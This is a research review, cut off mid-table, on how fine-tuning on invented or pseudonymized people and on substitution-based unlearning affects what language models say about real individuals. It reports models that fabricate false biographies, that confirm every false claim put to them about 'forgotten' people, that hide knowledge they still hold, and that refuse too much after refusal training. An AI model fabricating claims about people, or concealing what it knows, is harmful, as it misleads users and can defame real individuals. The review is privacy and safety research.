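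Other studies test this less directly. Landes and colleagues included no model trained on the original text, and Rezaei and colleagues included none trained on matching true passages.

Cohen and colleagues' three types of model would be enough for a first direct test if they were all given the same fine-tuning. Researchers could ask each one for the birthdays of real people who appear nowhere in the training text and count how often it gave a date instead of "I don't know".

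## Does fine-tuning on invented people damage what a model knows about real ones?

Fine-tuning on invented people can make a model worse at answering questions about the real world. Fine-tuning on true facts that the model doesn't already know does similar damage, so the problem seems to be that the facts are unfamiliar, not that they are false. Most of the experiments count the questions a model stops answering correctly. They give less evidence on whether it would start inventing birth dates or crimes for people it has never learned about.

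### Damage from true but unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 questions and answers from Wikidata. Many were about people, such as where someone was born or whom they married. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown to it if every answer was wrong. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size the same.

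The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned them all, they did a lot of harm. On questions that the original model had answered most reliably, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A version trained only on facts the model already knew well scored 98.4% after 50 passes.

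Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. The researchers fitted this formula, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 points. If the whole set were unknown facts, the drop would be 8.3 points on the kinds of question in the training set and 3.0 on other kinds. Even so, training on unknown facts about where places are could increase errors about who founded a company.

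Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake facts, which a model cannot already know, but worried that these would affect the model differently from real ones. If both the subject and the answer are fake, the test leaves out the common case of a model that has learned about someone but not where they were born. If the subject is real and the answer is fake, the new fact may contradict one the model already has, in which case training overwrites knowledge instead of adding to it. Pseudonymization produces fake subjects with fake answers when it changes both names and details, and real subjects with fake answers when it changes only the details.

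Replacing details should therefore matter most when the model already knows the real ones, as in a set of questions about presidents and film stars, because the fake details would be unfamiliar to it. Tennick's true record is probably as unfamiliar to a model as her fake one, so fine-tuning on either should do about the same damage.

### A habit of answering

A model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can reduce its total error on such questions by learning what their answers usually look like. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns a single "blind guess" this way and uses it when a later question is unfamiliar. The blind guess is the set of probabilities that best fits all the unfamiliar training examples together.

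They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

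A second test used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to random questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To learn when to abstain, a model therefore needs training examples that pair "I don't know" with questions it can't answer.

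Rewards had a similar effect. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored zero, they increasingly said it instead of guessing.

Gekhman and colleagues found that replacing unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" also prevented much of the damage from long training. When half the training examples were unknown to the model, its accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Further training didn't change that accuracy, and the share of questions it answered fell only slightly, to 55.6%.

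If a model is fine-tuned on questions about Greta Hollin and other invented people, and the answer is always an exact birth date, it should become more likely to give an exact date for an unfamiliar real person such as Tennick. But true birth dates would teach the same habit, as in pretraining. Kang and colleagues compared specific answers with abstentions, not true answers with fake ones.

Even before any fine-tuning, models can become overconfident about people who are not in their training data. For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The models put too much probability on particular wrong answers about people who were not in the training text, though less than they put on their answers about people who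 were. With no information about a person, a model should give each university a probability that matches how common it is in the population. The overconfidence appeared when the models began to learn facts about individuals. Each person's facts were consistent throughout the text, so contradictory data did not cause it.

### An experiment with 3,000 invented people

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested more directly what happens when a model learns about people who don't exist. They invented 3,000 people by pairing English first names with Chinese surnames, and gave each a birth year, death year, university major and university. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of them. They set aside 1,000 of those 2,000 for testing and used the other 1,000 as known people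 in fine-tuning. The 1,000 people left out of the pretraining were new to the model.

The comparison model was fine-tuned only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, the researchers used new people for all the questions on one attribute and left the questions on the other three attributes unchanged. They also tested every model on 1,000 real-world questions from Wikidata.

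| Attribute with new people | Right on that attribute, comparison model | Right on that attribute, after training on new people | Right on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half in every case, even though the test asked about people whose details the model had already learned. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 points, probably because the fine-tuning data still included known people for those attributes.

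The real-world column is the best evidence here that training on invented people can affect answers about real subjects. It may understate the effect, because the comparison model had also trained on thousands of biographies of invented people and may have lost some real knowledge before the comparison began. That model got only 19.9% of the questions right, although the researchers had chosen questions that the original model could answer at least some of the time. Differences in how the researchers asked the questions could also explain the low score.

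Dang and colleagues also ran a similar experiment with real facts, such as capitals and occupations, but they didn't compare true and invented data directly. Accuracy fell by 37% on the affected kind of question and by 7% on the wider set, relative to the comparison model. In the experiment with invented people, the average falls were 54% and 18%. The results confirm that true facts can do this damage too. They don't show that invented facts are worse, because the two experiments used different kinds of fact and prepared the models differently.

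A few new facts did severe damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. If it did contain some, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when new facts made up most of the examples. This may be a disadvantage of thorough pseudonymization, because a tool that replaces every birth date leaves none that the model already knows. Some known dates remain if the tool misses a few or if the dataset includes well-known people unaltered.

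The problem persisted in larger models. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 81% in a model with 8 billion parameters and by 74% in one with 32 billion, again relative to a comparison model. Real-world accuracy fell by 13% and 10%, respectively. Both models are small by current standards.

The errors mostly spread to questions with similar wording. The researchers trained models on reasoning questions about new people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and then varied the test questions. Accuracy fell by 26% on the original questions, by 19% on close paraphrases, and by 17% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. When the wording was different, accuracy fell by only about 6%, whether or not the meaning was the same. So a model fine-tuned on questions about invented people would probably make more errors about real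 people when a user's question is worded like the training questions.

### Less attention to the name

Dang and colleagues think these errors occur partly because the model puts less attention on the name in the question. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the model's next prediction. A model has to use Tennick's name to identify which university she attended. If it relies mainly on the words "which university", it can still name a university, but not necessarily hers.

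The researchers measured the model's attention to the name just before it answered. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was highest. As the share of new facts in the training set rose, accuracy and attention to names both fell.

To test whether the loss of attention to names caused the errors, the researchers penalized the model during training for changing the output of its attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on the real-world questions. But attention to names in the real-world questions fell further with the penalty than without it, so loss of attention to names can't fully explain the errors about the real world.

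Adding known facts at the end of training repaired most of the damage. The researchers fine-tuned a model on new facts, then on known facts, which made up the final 20% of the training data. Its accuracy on the four attributes came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and its accuracy on the real-world questions was slightly higher. Mixing the same known facts randomly into the training set worked less well. Ending with only 5% known facts still helped considerably.

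Accuracy also improved on an attribute that the researchers left out of the final batch, so the batch did more than refresh forgotten facts. The known facts apparently restored a general way of using names to find answers.

### A test with continued pretraining

An appendix to the same study describes a test closer to pretraining. The researchers joined questions and answers into continuous text and trained the model to predict all of it. As before, they took one attribute at a time from new people. They counted a fact as known if the model got it right with at least one of five sets of sample questions. Each cell shows accuracy on an attribute, first when the training text covered only known people and then when that attribute came from new people.

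| Training setup | Birth year | Death year | Major | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 68.4% | 42.9% → 36.8% | 43.0% → 42.6% |
| One sequence per update instead of 16 | 41.9% → 1.9% | 47.7% → 7.0% | 35.6% → 1.8% | 41.7% → 8.4% |
| Sequences of 32 tokens instead of 512 | 47.7% → 8.1% | 52.2% → 11.4% | 52.0% → 2.7% | 43.9% → 16.2% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% → 13.0% | 84.3% → 19.1% | 54.5% → 1.3% | 66.4% → 1.4% |

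The original setup did little harm, but in each of the other three, the model lost nearly all its knowledge of the affected attribute. Accuracy on majors fell to roughly the level of random guessing among the 50 majors. All three setups use more weight updates than the original, which Dang and colleagues think explains the difference.

With ten times as much data, training on one attribute also lowered accuracy on others. Training on new people's universities lowered accuracy on majors from 54.5% to 33.3%, and training on their majors lowered accuracy on universities from 66.4% to 48.8%. Accuracy on birth and death years hardly changed.

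Real pretraining involves far more updates than this, which might make the damage worse. But it also mixes personal details with a huge amount of other text, including many facts the model has already learned, and known facts prevented damage in the fine-tuning tests. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. It also used short questions and answers instead of documents, and the appendix has no results on real-world questions.

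### Fake names that resemble real ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why models lose old facts when they learn new ones. They fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on other facts it knew well rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy ended 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

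The small model's accuracy fell more on facts it had known less reliably, from about 64% to 43%. A model's knowledge of someone who appears in only a few documents is probably similarly unreliable. However, none of the questions were about people. They covered only which countries places are in, capitals, and the languages and countries of origin of creative works.

The researchers considered three explanations:

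- The model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge.
- It runs out of room, so new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To distinguish between them, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million places given blended names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million.

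If the cause were just a lack of capacity, a million codes should have done about as much damage as a million names. The type of answer made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or codes.

The researchers then made two intermediate types by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each type were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Each model then learned 10,000 facts.

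| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the same is true of people, realistic surrogates such as Greta Hollin would do more damage than codes because they share pieces with many real names. Nobody has repeated the graded test with people's names. Orla Tennick is just as name-like as Greta Hollin, so any extra damage would come from using realistic names instead of codes, whether those names are real or fake.

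### How new facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model as a memory that links names to answers. It represents each name as a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar names have similar vectors. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, training raises the score of "Greece" for that vector. It also raises the score for similar vectors, such as the one for Milan. The change in the score of an answer for an old name is approximately

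change = η × A × ρ

η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A depends on the answers involved and is large for "Greece" in this example. The overlap term, ρ (rho), is the similarity between the new name's vector and the old one's. If ρ is close to zero, as the account assumes for codes, training hardly affects the model's recall of the old fact. If ρ is large, "Greece" may eventually replace "Italy" as the model's answer for Milan.

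Many small changes add up. The total overlap for an old fact, S, is the number of new facts multiplied by the average of ρ². The model is more likely to forget the old fact when this ratio is small:

m / (η × √(S/d))

The margin, m, is how far the right answer's score was above the next-highest score before fine-tuning, and d is the length of the vectors. Facts the model barely recalls have small margins, which fits the larger losses among facts it recalled less reliably.

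The formula gives the right order within the graded test, but its calculations aren't precise. With the measured similarities, S is at least 200,000 for a million codes and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The codes should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The measured similarity may overstate the overlap that matters. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

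Changes inside the model also support this. Fine-tuning on codes shifted the model's representations of real places by about 5%, apparently because the model was learning the question format. Fine-tuning on name-like places shifted them by about 11%.

Zucchet and colleagues found signs of the same process with people. When they fine-tuned their small models on new invented people, accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made this worse. Including some of the earlier people in the fine-tuning data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

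Attention patterns stayed stable throughout, which conflicts with the explanation Dang and colleagues favor. The researchers also reproduced the main results in a simple network with no attention. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model lost just as much with the attention layers' weights frozen and only the other main layers able to change. Loss of attention to names may therefore result from interference in some models rather than being the original cause of the errors.

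If the interference account is right, using a new fake name in each document would probably be worse than using the same one throughout. Fifty documents about Tennick would introduce fifty unfamiliar names instead of one, so S would be larger for real people with similar names. If a tool changes her birth date but misses her name, the overlap is complete, and the fake date competes directly with any true date the model has learned.

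### Interference or habit?

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering can't easily explain their results. Models trained on codes and on name-like places had equal practice at answering questions about unfamiliar things, so such a habit should have damaged both equally.

That is a good argument about lost knowledge, but it has little bearing on invention, because the researchers counted how many real places the model stopped getting right. A habit of answering would mainly affect questions that the model could never answer, which is where Kang and colleagues found it. Their models still favored correct answers on familiar questions but guessed on unfamiliar ones. The habit could make a model invent a birthday for Tennick, which is a different error from the wrong birthplace that interference could produce for a film star.

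A model could also learn a habit that applies only to questions of a certain form. Codes are easy to tell apart from names, so a model might learn to guess about codes without becoming more likely to guess about people with ordinary names. A better test would fine-tune one model on invented people with realistic names and another on invented people with codes for names, then count how often each declines to answer questions about real people it had never learned about. None of these studies did this.

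### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Interference is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues reduced it with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far its answers can change:

1. They fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format.
2. They saved a frozen copy.
3. They continued training on known and new facts, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's.

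Accuracy on other well-known facts then fell only about 2 points from its peak, instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limited changes to the weights without using the model's answers worked much less well.

Another option was to train only the attention layers. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

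Both methods also helped with Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses that a developer might use for fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples, accuracy on a set of 229 facts was 7.4 points below the highest that any of the models reached. It was 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six questions, from where it started. Ordinary instruction data may therefore do much less harm than thousands of isolated new facts.

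Self-distillation protects old knowledge while letting the model learn nearly all the new facts, which would include fake ones, so a model fine-tuned on Greta Hollin's record could still accuse a real woman of that name of fraud. Training only the attention layers should keep out most of the fake details, but also any true facts that the developer wanted the model to learn.

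## What happens when a person is removed from a trained model by substitution?

A model trained to replace its knowledge of a real person with substitute answers often states false things about that person as fact. In one test, such a model agreed with every false statement researchers gave it about the people it had been trained to forget. Models trained to decline to answer, or to spread their probability over many answers, invent less about the person.

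Substitution affects a trained model in roughly the same way that pseudonymization affects training text, but it is much more intensive. An unlearning method can train a model on hundreds of passages about one person, whereas any one person's record is a tiny part of ordinary training text. These experiments therefore show how fake details can affect a model, but they don't measure how often this happens.

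### From a fictional wizard to real people

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels without retraining it from scratch. *Who's Harry Potter?* describes three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the novels, then compare its predictions with the original model's to find the words most closely tied to the books.
2. Replace distinctive expressions in the novels with generic ones, and record which words the model predicts for the altered text.
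3. Fine-tune the model to make those generic predictions when it reads the original text.

After this treatment, the model completed "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing him as "a British actor, writer, and director". It listed a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. If Harry Potter were a real person, the first answer would be a false biography. The method also left traces of the books in the model. In a small test reported in *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) got the model to mention Harry Potter again, and it attributed the series to Terry Pratchett, a real author who didn't write it.

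Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, adapted the idea to real people. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Orla Tennick, and a document about her contains the words "Orla Tennick works for". The revised method works like this:

1. Change her name to another, such as Greta Hollin, and tell the original model to complete a passage about Hollin.
2. Record the probability it gives to each possible next word.
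3. Wherever the model would write Hollin's name, move that probability back to Tennick's name.
4. Repeat this with 20 different names and average the results.
5. Train the model to give the averaged probabilities when it reads the original words about Tennick.

The third step keeps the model from answering about the wrong person. Without it, a model trained to forget a woman named Dany Robin gave Donald Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

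The averaging affects how much the model invents. With one substitute name, the model might strongly favor one employer, while averaging over 20 names spreads the probability across many. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on these flatter probabilities more often responded that they had no information, even though the Wikipedia pages used for training contained no such answers. The models were already chatbots that could decline questions, so the averaging probably brought out an existing behavior.

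The researchers tested this on 100 real people with little-read Wikipedia pages. With their version of the original method, 49% of the model's answers about the people it was meant to forget were that information was unavailable. The revised method raised this to 82% with one substitute name and 84% with 20. In all three cases, the remaining answers either revealed something true or invented something.

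Benedetto Varchi, for example, was an Italian humanist, historian and poet. When asked about his professions, the model treated with the original method gave an answer describing him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer. With the revised method and one substitute name, the answer described him as a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. With 20 substitute names, the answer was that the model couldn't find anyone named Benedetto Varchi.

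### How a false biography can get full marks

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers for quality and privacy. For quality, they told it to ignore factual accuracy and wrote that responses that "invent fabricated information about the subject are considered appropriate". For privacy, they told it to give the top mark to answers containing non-factual information. A model that named Pell Insurance as Tennick's employer could therefore get full marks on both.

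The researchers listed avoiding hallucination as a separate goal, meaning that a model should say when it lacks information. They measured this by how often the model said information was unavailable, but they also counted answers claiming that the person is fictional. A model could therefore call Tennick a fictional character and still pass all three tests. That statement is false, and it could harm her if, say, an employer was checking her background.

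Other tests don't measure invention. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) counts any answer except the true one as successful unlearning. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes 589 real biographies from Wikipedia and 405 synthetic ones with details such as birthdays, phone numbers and addresses. It scores models by whether an answer exactly matches the truth and how closely a completed sentence resembles the original. If the right birthday is 14 March, "2 October" and "I don't know" both count as forgetting it. None of the four methods tested removed the chosen biographies while keeping the others, but the results don't show how many false claims the models made.

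*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) avoids this problem by separately scoring true recall, plausible but incorrect information, and unrelated or incoherent fabrication. It reports that recall and hallucination moved in opposite directions when the forgotten knowledge was more entangled with other knowledge, so a falling recall score can hide a rise in false answers.

### What a model could say instead

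A developer removing Tennick can aim for several kinds of answer.

| Target | Possible answer to "Where does Orla Tennick work?" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | "She works for Pell Insurance." | The answer is false, and nothing warns the user |
| Refusal | "I can't share information about her." | The model may start refusing unrelated questions |
| "I don't know" | "I have no information about her." | The model may still hold the information |
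| Match a model retrained without her data | Whatever that model would say | That model may guess |

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) compared substitution with a method that removes the model's preference for any answer in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. For substitution, they had a model write passages about other people, inserted the target's name, and trained the model on the result, which is close to creating a name collision deliberately. For the other method, they generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trained the model to give every option the same probability.

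The researchers tested both methods on ten real people, using Llama 3.1 8B. The substitution model declined 9% of open questions about the forgotten people, compared with 93% for the model trained on equal probabilities. On a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 12% and 88%. The comparison somewhat favors the equal-probability method, because they adjusted its training until the model declined to write about the person. The substitution model's answers included the claim that Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, had been Chancellor of Germany.

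The 9% is far below the 82% that Liu and colleagues reported for a similar method with one substitute name. Sun and colleagues used a newer model and trained it on different passages, so the rate of invention after substitution seems to depend heavily on details like these.

More worryingly, the substitution model answered "Yes" to all 522 yes-or-no questions that proposed a false fact about a forgotten person, including 231 whose false answers had not appeared in its training. The original model had wrongly said "Yes" to between a third and a half of them. This tendency mostly affected questions containing the forgotten names, and it grew stronger as the method got better at hiding the true answers. If the same happened with Tennick, the model might confirm any accusation a user suggested.

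The substitution model also retained some of the true facts. When offered five possible answers, it chose the right one 37% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The model trained on equal probabilities scored 19%. The substitution model's result fits the earlier finding by Rezaei and colleagues that training on false facts can hide true ones without erasing them.

Answering "I don't know" can also hide knowledge. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested unlearning on hazardous biology questions, none of which were about people. One model trained to say "I don't know" still scored well when the questions were multiple-choice. A second model received the same training after another method had removed most of its knowledge of the subject. It declined 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after a follow-up. A method that instead steered the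 model's internal activity toward its own pattern for refusing raised the second figure to between 45% and 63%, depending on which removal method was used first.

A model that behaves as though it had been retrained without a person's data won't necessarily answer "I don't know" to questions about them. In a test with invented authors, Liu and colleagues compared their unlearned models with one that had never been trained on those authors. That model often strongly favored either the correct answer or the false alternatives, although it had no basis for choosing. Unlearning with one substitute name imitated this behavior better than averaging over 20 names, which spread probability more evenly across the answers. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model that behaves like a retrained one and a model that invents less.

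One example in *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows how much the target matters. The question was about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author whom the training data described as part of the LGBTQ+ community. The reference model for ideal forgetting produced meaningless repetition. One unlearned model invented a different answer about her identity, and another expressed uncertainty. One question can't show how common each outcome is, but for a real person the invented answer would be a false claim about a sensitive subject.

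### False answers about everyone else

Substitution may also increase errors on unrelated subjects. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to remove real public figures from two models. Two methods suppressed the true answers, two trained the model to refuse, and three trained it on false substitutes. The researchers then measured accuracy on knowledge the models should have kept and scores on HaluEval, a general hallucination test on which higher is better.

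| Method | Llama 3 8B, other knowledge | Llama 3 8B, HaluEval | Mistral 7B, other knowledge | Mistral 7B, HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 92% | 0.71 | 83% | 0.82 |
| Suppression | 73–79% | 0.66 | 58–65% | 0.77–0.80 |
| Refusal | 69–74% | 0.85–0.92 | 57–68% | 0.72–0.76 |
| Substitution | 41–53% | 0.38–0.45 | 37–59% | 0.34–0.71 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that training on false answers creates a lasting tendency to fabricate. Their work is some of the best evidence for the suspicion that a model trained on fake details will also invent facts about other subjects. However, substitution also destroyed more of the models' other knowledge, and a model that knows less will make more mistakes even if its tendency to fabricate is no stronger.

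A rough comparison is possible on Mistral, where one method of each kind left the model with almost the same accuracy on other knowledge, between 57% and 59%. Their HaluEval scores were 0.77 for suppression, 0.76 for refusal and 0.71 for substitution. Substitution still did worst, but by much less than the full table suggests. HaluEval consists of ChatGPT answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or not, so a low score may partly reflect trouble recognizing false answers. Similarly, the researchers think the high refusal scores on Llama may come from the model refusing too much.

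Neither Rezaei and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues trained a comparison model on true passages to check for this. Ye and colleagues used true passages only to study how training examples interact.

In their experiments, substitution removed people more thoroughly when the false details were consistent. Many substitution methods generate each false passage separately, so one may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages pushed the model's weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than a tenth of the pairs of true ones. The researchers then wrote 500 passages around one consistent false profile of each person. Accuracy about the forgotten people fell to 38%, compared with 49% for the contradictory passages, while accuracy on other knowledge stayed at about 57%. The benefit disappeared if even a tenth of the passages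 were contradictory.

Consistent fake details therefore hid the truth better, but they did so by teaching the model a coherent false biography. The paper doesn't report whether they also reduced hallucination on HaluEval.

Contradictory passages did harm, but Liu and colleagues got good results from averaging 20 substitutes. The passages probably did harm because each one pushes the model toward a different false answer. Averaging probably avoids this because every training example spreads the probability over many answers, so the examples don't conflict.

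### What does removal owe the person?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only removing the influence of specified data. If D is the full training data and F is the part to forget, the method succeeds when

difference between the unlearned model and a model trained on D without F ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is a small tolerance that the developer sets. If the retrained model would invent a birthday for Tennick, a successfully unlearned one may do so too. Yoon and colleagues accept that removing information can cause hallucination, but call this "orthogonal" to the goal of unlearning.

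The argument for this view is that it gives developers a definite requirement to meet. A model that has never trained on Tennick's record cannot be using that record, whatever it guesses about her. If developers only had to stop the model from answering questions about her, they could train it to refuse while her data still influenced it. The definition also preserves what the model learned from other people's data. If a newspaper article outside F reports Tennick's conviction, a correctly unlearned model may still report it. Yoon and colleagues want developers to state and test any requirement that the model stay silent about her as a separate policy.

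Critics judge substitution by what the person and the users see. Gu and colleagues count fabricated substitutes as dishonest and argue that they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty does. Ye and colleagues consider increased hallucination a more serious side effect than excessive refusal. The strongest argument on this side is that Tennick may be worse off than before if the model now calls her an arsonist instead of a fraudster. She asked for removal because of what people might learn about her from the model, and she would now have to disprove a crime that never happened. The developer could instead have trained the model to admit uncertainty. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that cautious unlearning can still lead a model to fill the gap with new fabrications, and therefore trained the model to say something like "I'm not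 sure" as part of the removal.

Yoon and colleagues defend only the guesses that a model makes because it lacks information, so their argument doesn't apply to substitution, in which a developer trains a false biography into the model. They class the Harry Potter method as knowledge editing because it overwrites a model's answers without removing the influence of the data.

The two sides disagree about whether unlearning has succeeded when a developer removes Tennick's record, retrains the model and finds that it guesses her birthday. Yoon and colleagues think it has, and they treat the guess as a separate problem. The critics think the job is unfinished until the model responds "I don't know." European data-protection law contains both a right to erasure and a requirement of accuracy, so a developer who had erased her data could still face a complaint about the guess.

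## Which ways of protecting personal details avoid teaching invention?

None of the studies below tested whether a method of protecting personal details stops a model from inventing facts about private people. The most promising approach combines replacing names with ones that nobody has, leaving personal details out of what the model learns to write, and training it to say "I don't know" about people it has no information on. Each method has some evidence behind it, but most of that evidence measures privacy or usefulness, not false statements.

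### Reading a detail without learning to write it

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token. A developer can leave chosen tokens out of it:

loss = sum over all tokens of (1 − m) × (−ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token, and m is 1 for a personal detail and 0 for anything else. If m is 1 for "14 March 1981" in a sentence from Orla Tennick's record, the model still reads the date and can use it to predict later words. But that sentence doesn't train it to write the date after her name, so the developer doesn't need a fake date.

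Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, trained models to fill in blanks in 928 hospital discharge summaries. They never blanked out an identifying word, so the models never practised restoring one. They counted names, dates and similar details as identifying, along with any word that appeared in only one patient's records.

After 16 passes through the data, RoBERTa Large had produced about 8% of the identifying words at least once with ordinary training, just under 6% when the researchers scrubbed the data by replacing names and other direct identifiers with "X", and about 1% with their own method. Scrubbing also removed useful context, which lowered the model's accuracy at filling in words from 83% to 79%. The researchers' method largely avoided this loss. After ordinary training, an attacker who accepted a 1% false-alarm rate could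 detect 31% of the patients whose records were in the training data, compared with 27% after scrubbing and 2% with the new method. The overall pattern was similar for sentences from court judgments.

The summaries already contained realistic surrogates in place of the patients' real details, so many of the identifying words the ordinary model produced were fake. It produced more of them as training went on. This supports the first step in the suspected chain, that models learn surrogates.

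The protection depends on which words the developer leaves out of the loss. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts about invented authors, leaving out only the authors' names. Names appeared in 4.1% of the model's answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model still answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning. If a developer left out only Tennick's name, a user who typed her name could still learn about her conviction.

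To protect her, the developer would have to leave out the details as well. Even then, a later mention that her birthday falls on Pi Day would reveal the date if the software missed it.

A program can also choose which words to leave out of the loss without a definition of what counts as personal. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which a public reference model assigns a probability to each run of a few tokens, and the program leaves out the least probable runs. The researchers put 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and recovery codes, into programming conversations, each value in 100 conversations. They then gave the fine-tuned model roughly the first three-quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete the rest. It succeeded for 66.3% of the values after ordinary training and 2.3% with the strictest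 masking. In pretraining, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

This method works less well for ordinary personal details. In a test of finding 82 types of personal information in text, it scored 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.785 for a specialized detector. A birthday is much less surprising than an account number, which is close to random, because a birthday has only 365 likely values and follows predictable words such as "born on".

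It is unknown whether leaving details out of the loss reduces invention. Wang and colleagues found in their test that 56% of the model's answers contained no correct information beyond what was in the question, but they don't say how many of these answers were inventions rather than admissions of ignorance. A model would still learn from the remaining text, such as biographies of famous people, that a date usually follows "born on".

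### Fake names that nobody has

Developers who use fake details can choose ones that don't look real. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* compares three ways of making fake details. The first replaces each value with a pseudo-word, made of random letters and digits in the same pattern. The second uses Faker, which supplies realistic values. The third is a hybrid that uses pseudo-words for names, streets, cities and companies, and Faker for most other details.

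| Type of fake | "Parker Friesen" becomes | "4:56 PM" becomes | Correct name ranked first | Fakes sharing a word with a real detail |
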